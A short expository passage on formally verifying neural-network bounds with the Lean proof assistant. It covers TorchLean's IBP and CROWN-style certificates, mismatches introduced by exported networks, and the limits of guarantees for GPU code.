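If the weights are public, the checking can be done with a proof assistant, a program that accepts a mathematical argument only if a small trusted core confirms every step. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) implements IBP and CROWN-style linear bounds in the proof assistant Lean. A fast external verifier can search for the bounds, but Lean checks the verifier's certificate against a formal definition of the network before accepting the result.

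Mistakes can also arise outside the bounding procedure. Verifiers usually work on an exported copy of a network, and the export can change details such as padding or the order of dimensions. A certificate may then hold for the exported copy but not for the original network. TorchLean addresses this by using the same graph to define both the network that runs and the network that Lean checks. Lean can interpret this graph with exact real numbers, single-precision numbers or intervals, so a theorem has to specify which arithmetic it covers.

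*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* gives general proofs about bounding rules. These proofs rule out a wrong formula, but not a rounding error or a programming mistake in a particular run. A certificate check can catch those errors. TorchLean can call GPU code for speed, but its guarantees don't cover that code, which George and colleagues treat as an external component that Lean has not verified.
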